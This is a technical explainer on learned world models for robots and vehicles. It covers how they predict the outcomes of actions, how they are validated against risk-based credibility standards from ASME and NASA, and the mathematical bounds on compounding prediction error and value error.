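# Learned world models in robots and vehicles: how to test them and when to act on them

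## What a learned world model is and how robots use one

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot or vehicle will observe next if it takes a given action. Engineers train it on recordings of camera images, the commands the machine carried out, and the images that followed. The trained network can predict the outcomes of actions that nobody has tried, such as what the camera would show if the gripper moved five centimetres to the left. A robot can use these predictions to choose its next movement, and its developers can use them to replace some slow and expensive experiments on the real machine.

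Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, when he proposed using recurrent neural networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) to predict future states and help train an agent. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with an agent that learned to play a video game inside a network's predictions. Researchers have since applied it to physical robots and cars.

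The term "world model" now covers so many systems that people disagree about what it means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it broadly, as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, built with finite computing resources. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It requires that a system predict change over time, that its predictions describe the external scene, and that they reflect what the robot does. The stricter definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular system, because they can check each condition. It also excludes some related systems that don't predict what happens next, such as a network that recognises cups or one that scores how well a task is going.

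### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a robot arm is fixed to a table, with a cup in front of it and a camera facing both. The arm runs a policy, a program that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes. The policy receives the current image and issues a command of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for its fingers. Here, the command lowers the open gripper by four centimetres, placing one finger inside the cup and the other outside.

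A world model takes the same image and the same command and predicts the result. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, write this as

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the scene at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $p$ is a probability distribution from which the model draws the next state. A distribution suits the problem better than a single answer, since the same command can end in different ways. The finger may slide in cleanly, or it may catch the rim and tip the cup.

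The camera gives an incomplete view of $s_t$: it does not show how heavy the cup is. So in practice the model starts from an observation $o_t$, often together with a few earlier ones, and a typical design works in three stages:

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = D(\hat{z}_{t+1})$$

The encoder $E$ turns the image into a latent state, a compressed code for the scene. The dynamics model $P$ predicts the latent state that follows the action. The decoder $D$ turns the predicted state into an image, in which the gripper is four centimetres lower. (Hats mark predicted quantities.) Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the predicted image and the recorded next image.

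Picking up the cup takes many such steps. To predict further ahead, the model takes its own prediction $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the next action as inputs for the next prediction. A sequence of predictions made this way is a rollout, and its horizon is the number of steps or the length of time it covers. At four steps a second, a five-second attempt at the cup needs a horizon of twenty steps, and an error at any step carries into all the later ones.

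Those twenty steps can be run in open loop or closed loop. In open loop, an engineer feeds the model the twenty commands from a recording of a real attempt and compares the predicted video with the recorded one. In closed loop, the policy chooses each command from the latest predicted image, and the model then predicts the next image. If the model puts the cup a centimetre too far to the right at step six, the policy will reach to the right at step seven, and from then on there is no recording of the same movements to compare with. A model can therefore predict well in open loop and still give misleading results in closed loop.

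How much to trust the predictions also depends on coverage, which is how well the training data represent the states and actions the model will face. If the recordings show ceramic mugs and slow movements from above, a transparent glass, a fast sideways sweep or a cup glued to the table is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in appearance, action or physical behaviour. The model still predicts an image in these cases, but the image may be a hallucination, a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen.

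### Simulators and video generators

Roboticists used conventional physics simulators to predict the effects of actions long before learned world models existed. To simulate pushing a cup, engineers specify its shape, mass and friction, along with the equations of contact, and the program computes the motion. If the simulated cup slides too far, they can correct the friction coefficient. A learned model has no friction coefficient to correct, because whatever it has learned about friction is spread across millions or billions of weights.

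With a learned world model, nobody has to build the scene. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo, the robot world model from Nvidia and several universities that Gao and colleagues describe, turns motor commands into predicted video without a physics engine, 3D meshes or hand-written dynamics. Hand-written physics is also hard to get right in the cases that matter most for handling objects. Wang and colleagues point out that contact is discontinuous, friction is hard to estimate and soft materials are hard to parameterise. However, a learned model lacks the readable rules of hand-written physics, so one has to judge it largely by checking its outputs against the real setup or a conventional simulator standing in for it as the reference environment.

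A learned world model closely resembles a video generator, and many started out as one. The difference is that a world model also takes the action $a_t$ as input. A generator that takes a first frame and perhaps a caption learns how scenes usually continue. In most recordings of an arm approaching a cup, the arm picks it up, so a generator will tend to show a successful grasp. A world model has to show a miss when the command sends the gripper three centimetres wide. Adding an action input does not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues observe that robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and that existing video world models often fail to respond to actions outside that pattern.

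### Predicting pixels or only latent states

DreamDojo outputs video. Strictly speaking it predicts in the latent code of a video compressor, but that code has to hold enough to redraw the frames. Other world models leave out the decoder altogether. One of them is V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, by masking parts of each clip and training the network to predict the code of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics model of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The main training error is the average distance between the predicted code and the code of the frame that actually followed:

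$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{z}_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1$$

V-JEPA 2-AC makes predictions without generating images. The argument for this design is that much of an image is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, so a model that must generate it all wastes capacity. Generating images is also slow. When Assran and colleagues planned robot movements on one graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per action, while a video-generating model from Nvidia's earlier Cosmos series needed 4 minutes to try a tenth as many candidates.

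The argument against latent prediction is that a person cannot look at a latent state and notice that the cup has vanished. The code may also drop details that are small in the image but decisive for the task. The Shanghai team's examples are thin obstacles and the contact between gripper and object. The team agrees with Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of latent prediction, that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what the code has lost. Orca, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, falls between the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *China's Orca world model matches specialized robotics systems*, it predicts the next state in an abstract internal representation, and separate modules turn that state into text, images or robot actions. Its images come from a ready-made image generator, though, so a convincing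 detail may owe more to the generator than to the predicted state.

A person can inspect the video a pixel model predicts, but this advantage is easy to overrate. Wang and colleagues warn that rollouts can look coherent while breaking the physical constraints that determine whether an action is possible. For example, most viewers won't notice if the fingers in a predicted video close two millimetres short of a cup's rim and the cup rises anyway.

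### DreamDojo as a worked example

Robot recordings are scarce because each one takes a robot and usually a human operator. Gao and colleagues therefore assembled 44,711 hours of first-person video of humans handling objects, nearly all of it crowdsourced, and trained their model on that before using any data from the target robot.

Human video comes without motor commands, but a world model needs an action for every step. The team solved this by using a separate network to compress the difference between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. The second half of that network has to rebuild the later frame using only the earlier frame and those numbers. Since the earlier frame already contains the table, the lighting and the cup, the most efficient use of the 32 numbers is to encode what moved. The team uses these numbers in place of the missing command and calls them a latent action.

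One of their experiments shows how much the stand-in contributes. They trained versions of the model with and without human video, adapted each to the same humanoid robot, and scored the predictions on objects and actions missing from the robot's training data. The score was peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-by-pixel comparison in which higher is better. On one test set, the model without human video scored 19.95. Pretraining on human video without any actions did not help, with a score of 19.92. Adding latent actions raised the score to 20.34, and using hand poses measured by a headset raised it to 20.47. On a second test set, video alone helped a little. The differences are small, but they support the point about $a_t$ that footage helps a world model less when the model has no information about which motion caused which change.

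The team next post-trains the model on one robot. They replace the layer that reads in the actions, since a robot's joint commands differ from the 32 numbers, and retrain the whole network on that robot's recordings. In the example of the arm and the cup, each call to the resulting model would take one image and twelve commands and return a little over a second of video.

That version is too slow for live use, at 2.72 frames a second. It builds each piece of video by removing noise in 35 passes, so the team trained a faster copy that needs only 4. The copy reaches 10.81 frames a second on one Nvidia H100 processor. Part of its training used its own earlier outputs as input, as happens in a rollout. Gao and colleagues report that a user can steer it in real time for more than a minute without degradation, but its signal-to-noise score over rollouts of 600 frames, or one minute, was slightly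 worse than the slow original's, at 13.1 compared with 14.1. Running at ten frames a second for a minute shows speed and stability, but it doesn't show whether the cup is still where a real cup would be at the end of that minute.

According to the paper, the model also does poorly on uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving, and it does not naturally support several camera views, which the best current policies rely on.

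### Four uses

A single network can have several uses. IT-Online's *NVIDIA launches open frontier foundation model for physical AI* (2026) reported that Cosmos 3, which Nvidia released in June 2026, can interpret video, predict future states of a scene, or serve as the basis of a model that outputs robot actions. It can also generate rare scenes, such as near-misses and unusual arrangements of objects in a warehouse, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. Nvidia says Cosmos 3 ranks first among open models on several benchmarks, but good results in one use are weak evidence of good results in another, and the uses below have quite different requirements.

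**Planning at run time.** Here the robot consults the model before each movement. V-JEPA 2-AC receives an image of the goal, say the gripper holding the cup, and encodes it as $z_g$. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{z}_{k+T}(a_1, \dots, a_T) - z_g \rVert_1$$

which is the distance between the predicted latent state after $T$ steps and the goal. It samples candidate actions, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new image and starts over, so that fresh observations correct the model's errors. In the timed comparison the planner tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, with a horizon of a single step. Assran and colleagues also capped each movement at about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were relatively out of distribution.

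They tested V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It grasped a cup in 13 of 20 real trials (attempts by the physical robot). Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions, succeeded in 3 of 20. With a box, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 5 of 20. It did better at picking up the cup and placing it elsewhere, with 16 of 20, although that task includes a grasp. The longer task came with intermediate goal images, which may explain the higher score, but with ten trials per laboratory, the difference may also be due to chance. The team had tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, so the figures apply to a favourable camera position.

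**Training a policy inside the model.** The policy practises in closed loop on predicted images. A scoring system rewards apparent success, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy accordingly. This practice can't break real objects, and nobody has to reset the scene between attempts. Wang and colleagues report that World-Gymnast, a current example, improved manipulation policies more than either further training on demonstrations or the same kind of practice in a conventional simulator. Once training ends, the robot can act without running the model, which makes it fast. But the policy keeps any mistakes it learned from the model, including tricks that work only because the model is wrong.

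**Comparing policies before deployment.** A developer with several versions of a policy wants to know which is best without running each one for days. Gao and colleagues tested whether DreamDojo could help, using a robot that packs fruit into a bag. They took versions of one policy from different points in its training and ran each in 20 scenes, once in reality and once in the model, for about 80 seconds at a time. People served as the judge, which decides whether a generated video shows success, though a vision-language model can also do this. The score was the share of five fruits that ended up in the bag. When averaged over the scenes, real and predicted scores had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

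The correlation is striking, but it covers only one task and versions of one policy, which are easy to rank if the early ones are much worse than the late ones. It also doesn't measure whether the predicted success rates match the real ones. The paper reports that success rates in DreamDojo are often higher than the real ones because the model has trouble producing subtle failures. This tendency to show a failed action as having succeeded is called success bias. A developer could use these results to pick the better of two versions for this task, but they would not justify telling a customer how often the robot will drop the fruit.

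**Watching for danger.** In this role, the model checks actions that a policy has proposed. Wang and colleagues describe Generative Predictive Control, which leaves an existing policy unchanged and adds a separately trained video world model. The policy proposes several short movements, the model predicts where each would lead, and the system ranks them by how feasible they appear. The same arrangement could reject a movement that would knock the cup onto the floor, although a ranking by feasibility may not catch harmful movements. Ranking also cannot help if every proposed movement would knock the cup over. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to harm, therefore needs its own safe action to fall back on.

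## Stating what the model must get right, and under which conditions

DreamDojo's results on fruit packing were good enough to pick the better of two policies, but not to promise a customer a success rate. So nobody can judge whether a model is accurate enough until someone names the decision that depends on it.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed how recent papers test their models and found that papers often claim more about what a model is useful for than their tests can establish, a recurring problem they call claim/evidence mismatch. For instance, a team may measure how closely predicted frames match recorded ones and present the model as a tool for comparing policies, although a model can produce plausible videos and still rank policies in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues consider a single score that ignores the intended use hard to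 defend. They accept video-quality scores for a model that is only meant to generate video. For a model that compares policies, they want closed-loop rollouts whose rankings or scores agree with reality. For a model that trains policies, they want a measured improvement in the real environment or a trusted simulator, plus tests of whether the training can exploit the model's errors.

### Context of use and model risk

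Engineers who rely on conventional simulations have faced this problem for longer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) addressed it for medical devices in its 2018 standard, V&V 40. The user starts with a question of interest, which is the decision or concern at hand, and then writes down a context of use. According to *In silico trials*, a paper on biomedical simulation, the context of use sets out the model's role and scope in answering the question, along with any other evidence that will be used in the decision.

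The user then assesses model risk, the possibility that relying on the model leads to a bad outcome. This risk depends on how much the model influences the decision relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the main principle of V&V 40 is that the credibility a model needs should be proportional to its risk. V&V 40 does not prescribe particular tests.

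*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two contexts of use for a simulation of the metal plates that surgeons use to fix broken ribs. In the first, the simulation is the only evidence that a modified plate is strong enough. In the second, the manufacturer also tests plates on a bench and relies mainly on those tests. The simulation has far more influence in the first context, so an error in it is more likely to go unnoticed there.

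NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) rates influence and consequence on five levels each and combines them in a grid. Influence runs from negligible, where ample test data from the real system exist, to controlling, where the model is the only source of information. Consequence runs from negligible to catastrophic, which for people means death or permanent disability. A red cell calls for full compliance with the standard. In a yellow cell, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide on compliance, and in a green cell there is no pressing need for it. A model with controlling influence falls in a red cell once the consequence reaches moderate, which includes minor injuries. If the consequence is catastrophic, no cell is green, even if the model's influence is negligible.

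The cells are judgements, not calculated probabilities, and NASA lets projects adjust them. ASME wrote for medical devices and NASA for spacecraft, but the approach also applies to robots and to simulated evidence in vehicle approval, because it starts from the decision rather than from how the model works.

### Verification, validation and credibility

NASA defines verification as determining whether a model complies with its own specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Verifying a robot arm's world model would catch a command in centimetres going into a network that expects metres, which is one reason NASA requires a record of units and coordinate frames. Validation would catch a prediction that a cup will rise when the fingers haven't touched it. Since a learned model has no readable physics to verify, its testers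 have to rely more on validation.

Validation covers only the conditions that were tested. NASA uses the term domain of validation for the region of inputs where the model's outputs compare favourably with the reference. It distinguishes this from the model's limits, the widest bounds within which the model produces any result. A learned world model still returns predictions for inputs unlike its training data, so its limits can be much wider than its domain of validation.

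NASA says a model's credibility, the quality that leads people to trust its results, can't be assessed directly, so reviewers grade separate factors from 0 to 4. For validation, a model gets a 2 if at least some important outputs match measurements from a representative system. A 3 requires all important outputs to match the real system in a representative environment, and a 4 requires every output to match it in its actual operating environment, over the full range of operation. Tests of the real arm in a laboratory copy of a warehouse could therefore support a 3 but not a 4. NASA also advises against combining the grades, so excellent data records can't make up for missing real trials.

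### Why a low average error can still give bad decisions

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, identified a problem in how engineers usually train these models. Training and control pursue different goals:

$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

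Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model assigns high probability to the next states $s'_i$ in the recordings. The controller searches for actions that earn a high reward $r$, a number that measures how well the task is going. The training goal doesn't include this reward, so training penalizes an error that ruins the task only as much as any other error of the same size.

The effect can be severe with camera images. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a model with limited capacity may learn to predict the background instead of small moving objects, because predicting the background reduces the average error more. Suppose the gap between a finger and the rim of a cup fills 40 pixels of a 256-by-256 image. Those pixels make up only 0.06% of the image, but whether the grasp works depends on the gap they show.

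Lambert and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also lead to better control. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run, and trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the runner. For each model, they compared the likelihood it gave to recorded movements with the reward a controller earned using it. On recordings of expert runs, a higher likelihood tended to go with a higher reward, with many exceptions. On data from across the whole range of states, there was no clear trend.

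They then took a cart model with which the controller earned a reward of 176 and searched for a version that would earn less reward without predicting worse. By changing only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, they reduced the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood on the validation data. Because the search was deliberate, it shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. The experiment with thousands of models gives better evidence of how often this happens, though only for two simulated tasks. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) reviewed later work in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that predictive accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of the actions.

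As one remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to errors close to an expert's path. This helped on the cart task when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Testers can use the idea more easily than trainers, by reporting errors separately for the moments that most affect the decision, such as the half-second when the fingers close.

### Errors that do not affect the decision

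Objective mismatch also has a more welcome side, which is that a model can be wrong about many things without doing any harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. They start from the Bellman operator, which rates a state $s$ by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

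Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, the model supplies the next state $S'$, the function $v$ gives the value of that state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts future value. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy and a function from these sets.

Suppose an upright cup is worth 1, a tipped cup is worth 0, and a certain movement tips the real cup one time in five. If we ignore the reward and the discount, the correct rating for that movement is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. A model that tips the cup one time in five also gives 0.8, even if it draws the wall in the wrong colour. If a second model draws the wall perfectly but tips the cup only one time in twenty, it gives 0.95, and a planner using it will take too many risks. A pixel-by-pixel comparison could easily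 favour the second model.

Suppose that a person sits to the left of the cup, so hot coffee spilling to the left is much worse than coffee spilling to the right. The model with the wrong wall colour may tip the cup at the correct rate but always to the right. It was good enough for the old function but fails on the new one. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and that including all of them leaves only a perfect model. Validation for one use therefore doesn't automatically extend to the next. This matters most when a policy trains inside the model, because the policy keeps changing and the model has to be right for every version.

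The theory requires exact equality, which no real model achieves, and someone has to know the relevant policies and values beforehand. A more practical approach is to let the model make a choice and measure what the choice costs. The AI company Reka does this in a 2026 benchmark. In Reka's *WorldModelGym*, the model receives a short history of observations and five sequences of actions, one of them random. It predicts the total reward of each, and the benchmark picks the sequence with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five, so it can calculate

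$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the random sequence}}$$

In one example, a robot arm has to press a button. The true rewards for the five sequences are 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33, with 33 for the random sequence. If the model leads to choosing the sequence that earns 620, the regret is 0, even if the model's images are poor. Choosing the one that earns 272 gives a regret of $(620-272)/(620-33) \approx 0.59$. Since guessing would find the best sequence one time in five, Reka also reports how far the predicted rewards were from the true ones.

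Reka says the test is open loop and does not capture behaviour over long horizons. The "real" outcomes come from video games and conventional simulators, not physical robots, and the score covers only harms included in the reward. An earlier version of Reka's *WorldModelGym* instead measured how much of its usual reward a fixed policy keeps when it receives only the model's predictions, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

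### Five conditions that set the required accuracy

How much regret is tolerable depends on where the robot works and what surrounds it.

The severity of harm comes first. It should be judged by the worst credible outcome rather than the typical one, because a robot arm that usually only nudges things can still break a finger.

Whether the harm can be undone matters almost as much. Wang and colleagues list irreversible changes among the basic difficulties of handling objects. If a failed grasp leaves everything as it was, the robot can try again. At V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate with cups, 13 in 20 trials, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. Real attempts may not be independent, because the same error in the model can spoil all three. If the object is a wine glass, the first failed grasp may break it, and the robot can't try again.

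Timing determines how far ahead the model has to be right. A real observation can correct a wrong prediction, but only if

$$t_{\text{see}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{see}}$ is the time until an observation reveals the error, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the robot needs to react and stop, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm occurs. Take an arm moving at half a metre per second towards a hand 20 centimetres away, so that $t_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.4 seconds. If the robot checks its camera every tenth of a second and needs 0.15 seconds to stop, it stops in time. If it carries out twelve commands lasting a little over a second before it looks again, it hits the hand. The camera also has to see the problem, and an arm can easily block the view of the hand it is about to hit.

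Operating conditions also drift as gripper pads wear down, suppliers change their packaging, and people move lamps. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) observes that objective mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, since the model can specialise in the data that the agent's policy produces, but becomes critical when the environment changes. NASA requires obsolescence criteria so that users know which changes to the real system invalidate the model.

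The last condition is whether a fallback exists. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, which concerns choosing the dose of a tuberculosis treatment, rates the consequence of a wrong decision as only medium, partly because a later experiment would detect a grossly unsuitable dose. A robot's fallback might be an emergency stop, a human operator or a safety filter. The fallback has to act before the harm occurs and shouldn't depend on the prediction that was wrong. Stopping isn't always safe, for example when a robot arm is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's lap.

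### One arm model, three decisions

The table applies these conditions to one arm and one world model. The ratings in the last row are illustrative readings of NASA's grid.

| | Choosing a grasp on a sponge | Choosing which policy to ship | Allowing motion beside a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must get right | Which grasp will hold | Which policy succeeds more often | Whether the arm could hit the person |
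| Worst credible harm | A dropped sponge | Unreliable robots at many customers | Severe or permanent injury |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, at once | Yes, at a cost | Often not |
| When does reality correct the error? | At the next image | Weeks later, through complaints | Possibly after the blow |
| Likely drift | Wet or worn sponges | New products and sites | New people, clothing and habits |
| Fallback | Try again | Return to the old policy | A separate sensor that stops the arm |
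| NASA's grid | Green | Red if the model is the only evidence | Red, or yellow at best |

Grasping the sponge is a low-risk decision even if the model controls it. The model can be wrong about how the sponge deforms, and even about the chance of success, as long as the grasp it rates highest holds. An afternoon of real grasp attempts is probably a better use of time than a long validation study.

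A wrong choice of which policy to ship looks just as harmless in any single attempt, but the developer copies it onto every robot it sells. The model's success bias may or may not change that choice. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of real attempts and policy B in 70%. If the model shows a fifth of each policy's failures as successes, its estimates are 84% and 76%, and A still ranks first. But if B fails mostly by narrow misses and the model shows 60% of B's failures as successes, B's estimate rises to 88% and B ranks first. So the developer has to check whether the bias is similar for both policies, which an average error over all videos won't show. Adding real trials reduces the model's influence on the decision. With moderate influence and a moderate consequence, the decision moves from red to yellow.

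Average error rates are of little use when an arm works beside a person. If the arm makes a thousand movements a day and the model misjudges one in a thousand, it makes one error a day, but the rate doesn't show whether that error causes a needless stop or a blow to the head. The person also moves independently of the robot's commands, and recordings of an arm working alone don't include such movement. Planning as slow as V-JEPA 2-AC's doesn't matter when the arm is handling a sponge, but it gives a person plenty of time to lean in. The sensible course is to reduce the model's influence. If a distance sensor decides when the arm must stop and the model only adds an early warning, the decision stays in yellow even if the consequence is catastrophic.

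### The written claim

NASA requires a record of the intended use, covering what the model represents, the intended domain of validation, the results to expect and the decisions they will inform. It also requires a record of acceptance criteria. NASA (2026) has since added an appendix on use statements to the draft handbook that accompanies the standard. For the choice between policies A and B, a developer might write:

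> The developer will use version 3 of the world model, together with real trials, to choose whether policy A or policy B runs the packing arms in one warehouse. The claim covers the 30 products on the attached list, the installed cameras and lamps, and gripper speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, with no person within reach. Under these conditions, 60-second closed-loop rollouts rank the better policy first in at least 19 of 20 test pairs whose real success rates differ by at least ten percentage points. The share of failures that the model shows as successes differs between A and B by at most ten percentage points. The model, or a monitor attached to it, flags at least 90% of scenes that contain an unlisted product. The claim does not cover the absolute success rate, training policies inside the model, or motion near people. It lapses if the gripper, the cameras, the product list or either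 policy changes. If any test refutes the claim, the developer will choose using real trials alone.

The numbers are invented, and a real developer would derive them from the consequences of a wrong choice. If a difference of five points in the success rate would lose a customer, a threshold of ten points is too loose. The developer should also fix the numbers before seeing any results, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that 17 of 20 was enough.

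For the sponge, it would be enough to state that the chosen grasp holds in at least eight of ten attempts and that the robot tries again when the grasp fails. A claim about moving the arm beside a person would need to state the maximum number of missed dangers per hour of operation, the maximum time from the first sign of danger to a full stop, and what stops the arm when the model is wrong.

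## How far ahead the model's predictions can be trusted

The sample claim for the packing arms relies on rollouts of 60 seconds, or 240 steps at four steps a second. A model can predict a single step very well and still be useless over 240. How quickly its errors grow depends on the model and on the physics of the task.

### How errors compound

Suppose the model misplaces the cup by at most $e$ in one step when it starts from an exact description of the scene. From the second step on, it starts from its own slightly wrong prediction, and the motion can shrink or grow that error. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so an error in its starting position shrinks over time. If a pencil is balanced on its tip, a tiny error in the starting angle can make the model predict that it falls the wrong way.

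Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two slightly different scenes that receive the same command. The error $E_n$ after $n$ steps then satisfies

$$E_n \le L\,E_{n-1} + e$$

where the first term is the old error after stretching and the second is the new error. Starting from $E_0 = 0$ and applying the rule $H$ times gives

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

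and if $L = 1$, the sum is simply $eH$.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for models that predict a probability distribution. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. The model and the real world each have a value of $L$, called the Lipschitz constant, and the theorem holds with the smaller of the two.

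The table shows the result for a one-step error of 1 mm and a task that tolerates 10 mm.

| $L$ | Largest error after 20 steps | Steps within 10 mm | Steps within 10 mm if $e$ falls to 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 mm | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 20 mm | 10 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 33 mm | 8 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 187 mm | 6 | 8 |

At $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds $e/(1-L) = 10$ mm, however long the rollout. At $L = 1.2$ the usable horizon is six steps, or a second and a half for the arm and the cup. The last column shows that a better network has limited benefit in this case. Halving the one-step error adds only two steps, whereas it would double the horizon at $L = 1$. Even a tenfold improvement only extends the horizon from 6 steps to 16.

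### Where the bound is loose, and where contact breaks it

The formula is often far too pessimistic. It uses the worst $e$ and the worst $L$ over every state and action, and it assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. Take a gripper with an error $x$ in its position and an error $y$ in its speed, and suppose that one step turns them into

$$x' = 0.5x + y, \qquad y' = 0.5y$$

A single step can multiply the combined error by about 1.2, because the error in speed feeds into the position. The formula therefore allows an error of roughly 200 mm after 20 steps. But the error in speed halves at every step and soon adds almost nothing to the position error, so with 1 mm of new error per step, the total stays below 6 mm however many steps the model predicts. However, Asadi and colleagues show that some simple linear systems do reach the formula's bound, so nobody can tighten it without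 knowing more about the task.

Contact causes the opposite problem. Two scenes can differ by only 1 mm in the finger's position, yet in one the finger slides into the cup, while in the other it catches the rim and the cup ends up 100 mm away. The difference grows a hundredfold in one step, so the real world's $L$ is at least 100. Using the model's $L$ instead doesn't help. If it is 1.2, the model's predictions for the two scenes differ by at most 1.2 mm, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than 49 mm. The bound still holds, but with $e$ above 49 mm it is useless for planning a grasp.

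This matters because engineers can limit $L$ during training, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents as a way to control compounding error. The limit is reasonable for smooth motion through the air. But at the rim of a cup, where the real outcome changes abruptly, it makes the model predict a gradual change.

The theorem also assumes that the actions are fixed in advance (open loop). In closed loop, an error in the predicted image also changes the next command. If each unit of error can shift the scene by an extra 0.2 units in this way, an $L$ of 1 becomes 1.2, and the largest possible error after 20 steps rises from 20 mm to 187 mm. Feedback can also reduce errors. A policy that steers the gripper towards the cup corrects small errors in the gripper's position, both in the model and in reality, but it can't correct an error in the predicted position of the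 cup.

### From wrong predictions to wrong values

A developer who compares policies or trains one may care less about millimetres than about the predicted reward. The simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, bounds the error in that prediction. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$\lvert \hat{V} - V \rvert \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

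$V$ is the total discounted reward that a policy earns in reality, and $\hat{V}$ is the total it earns in the model. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for one step. $\epsilon_P$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real probabilities of every next state, for the state and action where that sum is largest. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon, which is 20 steps when $\gamma = 0.95$. $V_{\max}$ also contains this factor, so the second term grows with the square of the horizon.

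If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, then $\epsilon_P = 0.02$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the total reward could be as high as 20 and the error bound is 3.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total could reach 100 and the bound is 99, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also notes that the original bound becomes vacuous at discount factors researchers commonly use, and derives the tightest possible one. A more careful calculation for this example gives some idea of the improvement. The predicted and real trajectories match for $n$ steps with a probability of at least $0.99^n$, and their rewards differ by at most 1 per step after they diverge. Adding up the discounted differences with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives an error of at most 50, which is about half the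 original bound but still half the range of possible totals.

The lemma has another weakness for robotics, which is that $\epsilon_P$ ignores distance. A model that always puts the cup 1 mm from its true position gets the maximum value of 2, and so does a model that puts it a metre away. Asadi and colleagues derive an alternative that counts distance, for a process with no choice of action:

$$\lvert \hat{V} - V \rvert \le \frac{\gamma\,K_R\,e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

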